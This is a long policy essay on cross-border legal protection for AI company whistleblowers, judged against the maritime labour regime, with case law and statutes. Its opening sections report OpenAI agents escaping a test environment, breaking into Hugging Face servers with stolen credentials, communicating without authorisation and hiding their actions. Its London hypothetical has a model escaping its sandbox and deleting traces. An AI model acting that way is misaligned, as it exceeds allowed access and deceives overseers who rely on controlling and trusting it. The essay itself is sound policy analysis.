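# Cross-border protection for AI company insiders who report safety risks, judged by the record of maritime labour enforcement

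## Why AI safety reports cross borders, and why shipping is a useful comparison

An AI insider is an employee, contractor, adviser or embedded evaluator (an outside tester who works within the company) with non-public knowledge of an AI company's systems. Insiders often learn of safety problems before regulators or customers could. They make a disclosure when they tell a manager, an authority or the public what they know about a safety risk or a breach of the rules. Retaliation is harm that a person suffers because of a disclosure, such as dismissal, loss of pay or exclusion from later jobs. Laws against retaliation are mostly national or local, but the AI industry operates across borders. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may have its head office in one country, some of its safety staff in another and customers nearly everywhere.

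Merchant shipping has had this problem for much longer. A seafarer from one country may work on a ship registered in a second, for an owner in a third, and meet an inspector in a fourth. Governments, shipowners and unions have spent decades working out how a worker in that position can complain safely. Their system of inspections, complaint procedures and penalties has run long enough to have a record, which the newer schemes for AI insiders mostly lack.

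### What insiders know, and who hears about it

Much of the evidence about an AI system's safety is first recorded in internal documents, such as pre-release test results, lists of monitoring gaps and security incident logs. Outsiders see little of this evidence, as the largest incident of 2026 shows. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that over the same summer OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

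Outsiders learned the details because OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. According to METR's report, as quoted in a reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the plan was for two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the first data had limitations. If invited experts needed three visits, a foreign regulator with no invitation would presumably see far less, unless somebody inside spoke up.

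Insiders who speak up suffer for it, or believe they will. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind protested in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers.

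Warnings from AI company insiders already reach legislators in other countries. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a Californian developer, in September 2026 and warned that the leading firms were "gambling with our lives". Within days, a British parliamentary committee had invited Coxon to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*). By early October, Coxon was also on the New York City Council's list of witnesses (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*). A week later, a former researcher at OpenAI, another American company, told British MPs that an Anthropic employee saw a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*).

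It is less clear what those legislators could do with it. When City AM asked the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, what authorities could do if a firm ignored warnings and released a dangerous model, he answered, "We don't think the UK has safeguards to stop that peril". A report can reach a government that is willing to listen but has no power to act, without ever reaching the government that has that power.

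### The London evaluator

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator in London tests new models for a Californian frontier developer. The developer's UK subsidiary employs the evaluator and sponsors their visa. A few weeks before a new model goes on sale in the European Union, the evaluator finds that in some test runs the model escapes its sealed test environment and then deletes the traces. The evaluator thinks the model is dangerous, but the release team in California thinks the test is faulty.

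British law governs the evaluator's job, and British immigration rules determine how long the evaluator may stay in the country without it. The full logs and the people who will decide on the release are in California. The EU is a market-access state, meaning a jurisdiction that can set conditions on a model because people buy or use it there, wherever the developer built it. The EU perhaps has the strongest reason to want the test result, but it has no connection with the person who holds it.

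If the evaluator writes to a regulator in the EU, a worker under British employment law has given a Californian company's confidential information to a European authority. A manager in California may decide on the dismissal, the London subsidiary then signs the letter, and the evaluator's visa begins to run out. Each of the three governments could reasonably say that the important part happened elsewhere.

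In a variant of the case, the evaluator does the same job in the same place, but a contractor in a fourth country supplies them to the developer. The developer can then remove the evaluator without dismissing anyone. It can ask the contractor for someone else, and the contractor can let the assignment lapse. An evaluator who wants to challenge this has a contract with a company that never worked on the model, perhaps under the law of a country where the evaluator has never worked.

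### How shipping divides responsibility

Shipping has been in this position for generations, and on a larger scale. *Day of the Seafarer* (Fuhrmann) puts the workforce at 2.5 million people on 74,000 vessels. *Myth and reality on human rights at sea* (Cui, Cao and Zhang, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a shell company in a tax haven owns the ship, a management firm in another country runs it, and the ship flies the flag of a third country.

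That third country is the flag state, which registers the ship and whose law governs life on board. The United Nations law of the sea convention gives it duties over labour conditions and crewing, a point repeated in the preamble to the main maritime labour treaty (text on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv). Some flag states run open registries, which accept ships from owners of any country.

A port state is a country whose port a foreign ship enters. Its officials may board the ship, check it against international rules and, if the faults are serious enough, keep it in port. This is called port state control. The labour-supply state is the country where seafarers sign up for work, often through a crewing agency that finds crew for a shipowner.

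These parties are tied together by the Maritime Labour Convention (MLC) of 2006, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. In the late 1990s the ILO concluded that many of its older instruments for seafarers were out of date or poorly ratified, as the union leader Mark Dickinson told Lloyd's List. Governments, shipowners and seafarers' representatives negotiated a replacement. According to a joint statement in Maritime Professional's *Organizations Release Joint Support Statement on Maritime Labour Convention 20th Anniversary* (2026), the MLC merged around seventy instruments into one set of enforceable minimum standards, including standards on wages, hours of work and rest, medical care, accommodation and the journey home.

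The MLC entered into force on 20 August 2013, a year after it gathered 30 ratifications from countries with at least a third of the world's shipping tonnage. In September 2026 the ITF, the global federation of transport unions, counted 113 parties with 96.6% of world gross tonnage (a measure of ships' internal volume). The United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, had not joined by the start of 2026.

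However, a country cannot shield its ships simply by staying out of the treaty. *ILO MLC Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the shipowners' association ICS, describes a "no more favourable treatment" clause, under which ships from countries outside the treaty should gain no competitive advantage when they call at a port inside it. Port states therefore hold these ships to the same standards as all others. The clause has limits, because an inspector in Rotterdam, for example, can examine a ship but not a recruitment agency's office in Manila. *MGN 476 (M) Amendment 1 MLC 2006*, a British government notice, warns seafarers that if the flag state has not ratified the treaty, the shipowner has no duty to use a recruitment agency that applies MLC standards, and the agency might charge them.

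The table sets the parties in shipping beside those in the London case.

| In shipping | Role | Nearest match in the London case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seafarer | Works and lives on board, often for months | The evaluator | The evaluator goes home at night and has scarcer skills to sell |
| Flag state | Registers the ship; its law governs life on board | The United States and California for the developer, the UK for the job | Two countries share what one flag state does |
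| Port state | Inspects visiting ships and can detain them | The EU, as market-access state | Neither the worker nor the logs are there |
| Labour-supply state | Home of the crew and of many crewing agencies | The evaluator's home country; in the variant, the contractor's country | Neither has a settled part in AI safety |
| Shipowner | Carries responsibility for operating the ship | The Californian developer | No treaty settles which company must answer to the worker |
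| Crewing agency | Recruits seafarers or places them with a shipowner | The contractor in the variant; in part, the UK subsidiary | The subsidiary belongs to the developer |
| Union inspectors | Visit ships and help crews recover unpaid wages | None; outside evaluators such as METR come closest | They enter by the company's invitation and do not represent its staff |

The ILO treaty text defines the shipowner as the owner "or another organization or person", such as a manager or agent, that has assumed responsibility for operating the ship. This gives a crew facing a chain of shell companies one party who must answer for their conditions. The evaluator in the contractor variant would benefit from such a rule.

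### Where the comparison is weak

The first difficulty with the comparison is that AI insiders' warnings can be harder to check than most seafarers' complaints, which concern pay, hours and living conditions. An inspector can compare a wage account with a contract, or look in the galley, and often settle the matter on the spot. Coxon told the BBC that there was a "strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Other people in the industry dispute this, and no official can settle the disagreement by inspection. The five per cent estimate that reached British MPs is also a judgement, and an equally well-informed colleague might put the risk at a tenth of that figure or five times it.

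Seafarers can also point to a written standard when they complain. By contrast, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal, so an insider may be right about the danger and still have no broken rule to report.

This weakness affects some claims more than others. Some claims are questions of fact, such as whether OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers or whether a company ran the tests it said it ran. The London evaluator's report contains both factual claims and judgements. A competent outsider with the logs could check the claim that the model left its test environment in a given number of runs. Whether this makes the model too dangerous to sell is a judgement, and the release team's view that the test was faulty falls somewhere between fact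 and judgement. Maritime experience is relevant mainly to the claims that somebody can check.

A cargo ship has to enter ports to make money, and when it does, the crew, the papers and the ship itself, which is very expensive, all come within reach of the same official. An AI model reaches European customers over a network. The EU might block its sale, which is a serious threat to a developer, but the model's arrival doesn't give officials the chance to interview the developer's staff, as a ship's arrival does with its crew. A developer can also leave Europe out of a launch and sell elsewhere in the meantime, but a ship with cargo bound for Rotterdam has no close equivalent to that option.

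Seafarers also have far less bargaining power than AI researchers. They may be away from home for up to 11 months, living where they work, and Cui and colleagues list unpaid wages, excessive hours and refusal of the passage home among the abuses that persist. Few deckhands could speak out publicly or risk large sums of money as AI company staff have done. More than a thousand staff members of leading AI companies, by NPR's count, signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. One researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 risked nearly $2 million of equity to be free to criticise the company.

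Still, AI researchers' circumstances vary widely. Someone whose right to live in Britain depends on their employer, or who works through a contractor abroad, is much closer to a seafarer's position than a well-known scientist who has savings and doesn't need a visa. The maritime comparison may well be too pessimistic for that scientist.

### Why the record is still useful

Supporters and critics of the MLC disagree about how well it works, so it should not be treated as a finished model to copy. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, says in a statement quoted by Fuhrmann that shipping is safer and more predictable where states apply the convention fully, but concedes that some do not. Cui and colleagues are harsher, writing that seafarers' rights exist "primarily on paper". In 2025, twelve years after the treaty took effect, they were still calling for stronger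 ways to report abuse without fear of retaliation. Both views could be right, since a good rule can go unapplied on a badly run ship.

The disagreement is part of what makes shipping useful to anyone designing protection for AI insiders. Proposals in AI policy tend to consist of rights that nobody has yet tried to use across a border. People in shipping have tried to use such rights, under one treaty and with many different governments, and some of the attempts went badly. When an owner abandons a ship, leaving the crew on board without pay, the MLC gives duties to the flag state, the port state and the labour-supply state. The Greek shipping magazine Naftika Chronika observes that in practice these cases get muddled between jurisdictions and the owner usually escapes liability. The same could easily happen in the London evaluator's case, since the problem has little to do with whether the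 complaint concerns wages or a test result.

The same goes for whether workers use a complaint channel that their employer runs, whether a promise of confidentiality holds when only a handful of people could have known the fact in the complaint, and whether a person who has gone home, or has had to leave the country, can still get a remedy. The answers depend mostly on who has power over whom, and in which country. But some inferences from shipping to AI are safer than others. A mechanism that fails seafarers because they cannot afford a lawyer might work for researchers who can. If a mechanism works because an inspector can read a payslip, that is poor evidence that it would work in a dispute about what a model did in a test. AI regulators will need their own technical judges for those disputes.

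## Which AI insiders current laws protect, and where that protection stops

The Maritime Labour Convention covers almost anyone who works on board a ship, regardless of nationality or who signed the contract. Each law that protects AI insiders is narrower, covering only certain workers, kinds of information and recipients. Each also has a territorial limit, which judges often had to set because the legislature did not. An insider must meet all four conditions, so a tester who reports a real danger may have no protection if the law doesn't cover the office that received the report or the country the tester reported from.

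### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law against retaliation toward private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate statutes for industries such as railways and food, and state laws cover some of the gaps, as the research institute LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. California matters most for AI because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

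California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report a breach of any federal, state or local law. They can report it to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred. But the section doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model, with a little coaxing, provides very effective help in making biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and no rule forbids this, a tester who warns the government has no claim under section 1102.5.

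SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has partly filled that gap since January 2026. According to METR's summary of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026, the Act gives special protection to California-based employees whose job is to assess or manage risk. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from an AI system that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes autonomously, or is no longer under control. The Act protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority over the risk, but not to newspapers or foreign regulators.

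SB 53 also made section 1102.5 more useful to employees without safety duties. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking the framework breaks California law. Section 1102.5 therefore protects any California-based employee who reports such a breach. A data-centre technician who reported that the company had skipped a test it had promised to run would be protected, although SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause would not cover them.

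Illinois and New York have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, gives safety staff more places to report, including the state's emergency management agency. It also amends the state's general whistleblower statute to protect good-faith disclosures of violations, without specifying who may receive them. METR thinks the amendment may cover disclosure to the press or the public, which would be unusual in American law.

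New York's RAISE Act is close to SB 53 in most respects, but the state's general labour law is probably more useful to an insider because it covers independent contractors and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even where nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that protects such warnings, but LawAI finds nearly the same wording in Illinois' general statute, so Illinois may protect them too.

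### The argument over SB 53's narrow coverage

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published in the San Francisco Public Press, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility under SB 53. An earlier draft, which LawAI analysed, would have covered contractors as well as employees, but it set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The final law excludes contractors but lowers the threshold, which makes it easier to use for the employees it covers.

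LawAI considered even the draft too demanding. It gave the example of a model that provides expert guidance on conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. The danger could be grave, but neither the draft nor the enacted law lists conventional explosives among the routes to catastrophe. For this reason, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend leaving the list of routes open in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to good practice. The restriction to safety staff also creates uncertainty. A security engineer may be the first to notice that a model has used stolen credentials, but would have to work out whether their job counts as managing catastrophic risk before deciding whether to speak.

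The case for narrow coverage is partly political. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious safety bill, in 2024. Some prominent opponents of that bill later approved of SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. SB 53's narrow protection is worth more to a safety researcher in San Francisco than the broader protection in the vetoed bill, because it has been in force since January.

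There is also a case for limiting protection to safety staff. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company hire a rival's employee and collect the rival's secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Such a law could also help spread information about dangerous capabilities. Safety staff already handle this information and can judge what a test result means better than most colleagues. Employees outside the safety teams can still use section 1102.5 to report breaches of the law.

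These arguments justify the short list of recipients better than they justify leaving out contractors, because a contractor's report to the Attorney General exposes no more secrets than an employee's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommended both clear whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, but SB 53's whistleblower clause covers only employees.

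### The federal bill

The most substantial U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which is before Congress as S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the Senate version in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply well beyond frontier developers.

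The bill protects three kinds of report:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The insider needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. They may report it to a supervisor, a colleague with power to act, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. An insider who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary reaches no final decision within 180 days, the insider could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes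 legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force the dispute into arbitration first.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) examined the bill for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at frontier developers. They want Congress to pass the bill but found gaps, the most worrying of which may be the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The federal law for government employees protects a report of substantial and specific danger regardless of how anyone responded. Under the AI bill, an insider might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In the London case, the developer might argue that the release team responded appropriately by reviewing the evaluator's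 result and finding the test faulty.

The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work. A researcher at an independent testing organisation is paid by that organisation, which may have only an unpaid partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues point out that, on a plain reading, the bill does not protect this researcher against the developer whose conduct they want to report. Their amendment would cover anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to safety information about it, under a written agreement. It would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work.

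The bill has no immigration provisions either. A dismissed employee in California whose visa depends on the job might have to leave the country long before the Labor Department finishes its inquiry. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, which are appearing faster than federal ones, and to make clear that compensation includes lost equity.

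AIWI's publications differ on whether the law should protect insiders who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when serious danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, writing in the same month, advise against including this protection in American legislation because it has no precedent there. If METR is right about Illinois, the state may set that precedent in January. Ganz and Koch also raise a problem specific to people whose job is to find danger. If a tester reports a dangerous result, the employer can argue that the tester was only doing their job and made no protected disclosure. The federal bill has no clause that rules out this argument.

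By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page lists it at the committee stage in the Senate, with no linked hearings or other activity. Senators Grassley and Coons gave it a better chance in June by offering nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still pressing for additions to that bill in November, but the additions it mentions concern chip exports. If the whistleblower bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

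### What federal pre-emption could remove

Congress could also reduce protection by overriding state law (pre-emption). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That restriction could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

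In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the new bill drops the earlier draft's whistleblower provisions but creates a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public can report incidents. The bill would pre-empt state law on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not general law. The sponsor's summary nevertheless names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would override. By September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. That month, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

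A whistleblower statute can lose much of its value without any change to its text if Congress pre-empts the state rules it relies on. In a coalition letter opposing pre-emption, Transparency International U.S. (2025) pointed out that many concerns "would no longer be violations of a law" once such rules were gone. For example, California's section 1102.5, a general employment law, would probably survive, but if Congress cancelled the state duty to follow a published safety framework, employees could no longer rely on that duty when reporting a breach.

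The FRONTIER Act would partly make up for this loss by creating a federal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, since section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. But developers would have at least a year after enactment to produce their frameworks. If the state duties ended on the day the Act passed, employees could have no state or federal framework duty to cite during that time. SB 53's separate clause for safety staff might survive, depending on whether courts saw it as employment law or as part of California's transparency regime.

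The FRONTIER Act would also create a new group of insiders, the staff of licensed independent organisations that would assess the safety arrangements of the very largest developers. These staff would see evidence that no regulator has seen. Without whistleblower provisions in the Act, their protection would depend on whatever state law covered them.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) covers a much wider group, including employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people working for contractors and suppliers. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, so courts have had only four months to interpret it. Developers of general-purpose models had acquired their main duties a year earlier, and during that year insiders had only indirect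 protection, through rules on subjects such as product safety and data protection. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act dealt largely with the timetable for high-risk systems and did not change Article 87.

To be protected under the directive, an insider must report a breach of EU law, not just a danger. California's older rule is similar, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an insider can often describe a serious danger as a possible breach. The directive covers breaches that have happened and those that are very likely to happen. Insiders may report to the company, a national authority or an EU body, including the Commission's AI Office, which has an online reporting tool. The directive also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

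Insiders outside the EU will find protection hard to enforce. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, so a worker who suffers retaliation has to use one of those national laws. METR says the enforceable protection covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Other workers have a weaker substitute in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. The signatories promise not to retaliate against employees who report information about systemic risk to the authorities. A worker in London or San Francisco could tell the AI Office that a company had broken this promise, but could hardly ask an employment tribunal to enforce it.

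Britain protects workers who report wrongdoing through the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, danger to anyone's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these. The Act sets no casualty threshold. It also covers failures anywhere in the world, including breaches of foreign law, so a worker in London can make a protected disclosure in Britain about a likely breach of the EU's AI Act in California.

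British law is stricter about recipients. A worker can report to the employer fairly freely, and to an official body on a statutory list if the matter falls within that body's remit. In 2025 the list named no body for frontier AI safety. It included members of the House of Commons, but only for matters it also assigned to someone else. A report to a foreign regulator must meet the conditions for wider disclosures. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. Usually they must also have told the employer first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

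### China

China has no whistleblower law written for AI insiders. Its Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the informant's details confidential. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to cut a worker's pay or end the contract because the worker reported a safety problem, but it is about industrial accidents, and applying it to a warning about a language model would stretch it considerably. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI let users complain to the authorities but give staff no separate protection.

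An engineer at a Chinese developer would therefore depend on general labour law and on how officials chose to treat the report. A report to the EU's AI Office would be even riskier, because China's state secrets laws could apply. The AI Office may one day need such reports, since Europeans also use Chinese models.

### When the insider works abroad

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Ruben Carnero, an Argentine, worked for Latin American subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, a medical device company in Massachusetts, and told the parent company that subsidiaries were inflating their sales figures. After losing his job, he sued the parent under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. In Carnero v. Boston Scientific (2006), a federal appeals court applied this presumption and rejected his claim.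 It noted that Congress had extended a criminal provision of the Act overseas, but not the provision protecting employees who report fraud.

Liu Meng-Lin, who lived in Taiwan, had even weaker links with the United States. He was a compliance officer for the Chinese healthcare business of Siemens, a German company with shares listed in New York, and he reported suspected bribery in sales to China and North Korea. Another appeals court held in Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens (2014) that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, did not protect him. The worker, the employer, the alleged bribery and the internal reports were all abroad, and the court did not consider a stock exchange listing enough to make the case domestic.

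The London evaluator has stronger links to the United States than Liu had, and if a manager in California decided on the dismissal, a lawyer could argue that the retaliation took place there. Carnero's case suggests that argument could fail, though, since his employer also had an American parent company and he had reported to it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't mention staff abroad, and AIWI's proposed amendments wouldn't change that.

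Congress has extended whistleblower law to related companies before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress brought subsidiaries into the law in 2010, and in Lawson v. FMR (2014) the Supreme Court read it to cover employees of a listed company's contractors. Neither change covered overseas workers, and courts continued to reject their claims. In 1991, Congress had expressly extended discrimination law to American citizens who work abroad for American-controlled companies. A similar clause for AI insiders would help the London evaluator only if they were an American citizen.

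British courts look more closely at the person's working life. In Lawson v Serco (2006), the House of Lords considered a security worker employed by a British company on Ascension Island, a British territory in the South Atlantic. The judges said that protection against unfair dismissal ordinarily covers people who are working in Great Britain when they are dismissed. They made exceptions for some people working abroad, including Lawson, whose workplace was in effect a British outpost.

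The Supreme Court took a more flexible view in Ravat v Halliburton (2012). Ravat lived in Preston, England, and worked in Libya, alternating 28 days there with 28 days at home. His employer was a British company in the Halliburton group. The court decided that British law protected him because his employment had a strong enough connection with Great Britain and its employment law. Both cases concerned unfair dismissal, but tribunals take the same approach to whistleblowing claims. A safety researcher sent from a London office to California for three months might well keep British protection. A colleague hired in Singapore by the Californian parent probably has neither British nor American protection.

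### Contracts that choose a law

Employers usually draft the employment contract and may choose a law that suits them. Under Article 8 of Rome I, an EU regulation that Britain kept in its own law after Brexit, the chosen law governs the contract, but the employee keeps the mandatory protections of the country where, or from which, they habitually work. A clause choosing Californian law therefore cannot remove a London employee's protection under the Employment Rights Act. The Act's own terms also say that it applies whatever law governs the contract.

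California protects its own workers in a similar way. Under section 925 of the Labor Code, an employer cannot make someone who mainly lives and works in California agree, as a condition of the job, to have disputes that arise there decided elsewhere or to give up the protection of Californian law. The section does not cover employees whose own lawyer negotiated the clause, which could leave some of the best-paid researchers unprotected.

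Both rules tie workers' protections to the place where they work, so they don't give a worker in London the protections that apply at headquarters. Even if the London contract names Californian law, SB 53 still limits who counts as a protected employee.

### The London evaluator under each law

A colleague doing the same tests in San Francisco would be in a fairly good position. Their job is to assess risk, and SB 53 lists loss of control as one of the routes to harm it covers. If they reasonably believed that the model posed a danger on the scale the law requires, they could tell the Attorney General and be protected. The London evaluator has the same evidence but would not have this protection because of where they work.

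| Law | Evaluator on the UK subsidiary's payroll | Evaluator whom a contractor in a fourth country supplies | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably no | No | Aimed at employees in California and breaches of American law |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Covers California-based risk staff, not contractors |
| New York general law and RAISE Act | No | No | The job has no link with New York |
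| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | The job has no link with Illinois |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | Probably no | Probably no | Says nothing about work abroad; the developer does not pay the evaluator |
| EU directive and Article 87 | The AI Office can take the report; protection from dismissal is doubtful | Possible if the contractor is in the EU and local law governs the contract | Workers must enforce it through a member state's law |
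| UK, Employment Rights Act | Yes | Probably yes | Work in London; a report to the EU must meet extra conditions |
| Chinese law | No | No, unless perhaps the contractor is Chinese | The job has no link with China |

British law therefore gives the evaluator their best chance. A report to the release team in California should count as a protected disclosure, because the Act lets a worker report directly to another company when the failure is mainly that company's responsibility. If the release team dismisses the finding, the evaluator can take substantially the same information to the AI Office, provided this is reasonable. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was and how the company had responded to the first report. It would also consider whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence that the London subsidiary owed to someone else, and the Californian parent would certainly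 argue that it did.

The London subsidiary might also claim that it knew nothing of the evaluator's report and was only carrying out a staffing decision made in California. In Royal Mail v Jhuti (2019), the Supreme Court refused to let an employer rely on the decision-maker's ignorance when a manager senior to the employee had invented the reason for dismissal. That case involved a single employer, but its reasoning ought to apply to a manager at the parent company who controls the evaluator's work.

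In the contractor variant, the evaluator still works in London, so Rome I preserves their British protections even if the contract names the law of the contractor's country. The Employment Rights Act defines "worker" more widely for whistleblowing than for most other purposes, and includes people whom one company supplies to another, so long as the companies largely set the terms of the work. In McTigue v University Hospital Bristol (2016), an appeal tribunal held that a nurse on an agency's payroll could also bring a claim against the hospital trust where she worked, if the trust had substantially determined her terms. An evaluator in a similar position could claim against the developer for asking the contractor to replace them. A sought-after specialist who had negotiated their own terms might find it harder to meet the definition than an ordinary agency worker would.

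British law covers staff of an independent testing organisation less clearly, because their employer may be running its own study rather than supplying workers to the developer. The developer could respond to an unwelcome report by ending the organisation's access, without acting against the person who reported. The EU directive addresses this more directly by protecting organisations connected with the person who reports and counting the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation.

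## Inspection by states that did not register the ship

A port state is in much the same position as the EU in the London case. It has the ship in its port, but it did not register the ship or approve the crew's contracts, and few of the crew are its citizens. The Paris MoU (2026), a group of maritime authorities in Europe and Canada that coordinate their inspections, describes port state control as a way to enforce the rules when the owner and the flag state have failed to do so.

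### What inspectors check on board

An inspection starts with paperwork, according to the Paris MoU's instructions to its inspectors, *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2026). A ship of more than 500 gross tonnage must carry a maritime labour certificate issued by the flag state or by a private classification society acting for it. A declaration of maritime labour compliance is attached to the certificate. In the first part, the flag state or the society lists the national rules that apply. In the second, the shipowner explains how the ship will keep to those rules between inspections. The inspector also looks at employment agreements, medical certificates, records of working hours or rest, and proof of insurance for the crew's journey home.

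Seafarers' Rights International explains that if the certificate and declaration are valid, the inspector normally has to end the inspection. Going further requires "clear grounds", such as missing, invalid or falsely maintained documents, signs on board that conditions may breach the treaty, reason to think that the ship changed flag to avoid the treaty, or a complaint.

A more detailed inspection can cover any of 16 areas, including wages, hours, food, accommodation and medical care. The inspector may also interview crew members in private. The Paris MoU advises inspectors to pick names from the crew list in front of the master, so that the choice looks impartial, and to include people they did not meet while touring the ship. They should then see each person alone in a closed room, for about the same length of time. If someone reveals something, these steps make it harder for the master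 to work out who it was.

### Detention and release

Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency. They must stop the ship from sailing if conditions are clearly hazardous to the crew's safety, health or security, or if the breach of the treaty is serious or repeated. Breaches of seafarers' rights count, so an inspector can hold a seaworthy ship over unpaid wages. The Paris MoU's examples of possible grounds for detention also include a crew member under 16, missing insurance for the crew's journey home, and records of working hours falsified to hide overwork. According to the instructions, evidence about wages may be hard to find on board. An inspector who cannot confirm underpayment may put the crew in touch with a union or pass the case to an authority on shore.

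The ship may leave once the owner has corrected the fault, or once the inspector has accepted a plan for correcting it. The owner drafts this plan and the flag state or classification society validates it. The inspector then considers, among other things, the length of the next voyage, the ship's record and whether the owner could fix the problem in port. The MLC has no procedure for following up these plans, so the Paris MoU keeps a warning on the ship's entry in its shared database until the owner has completed the plan.

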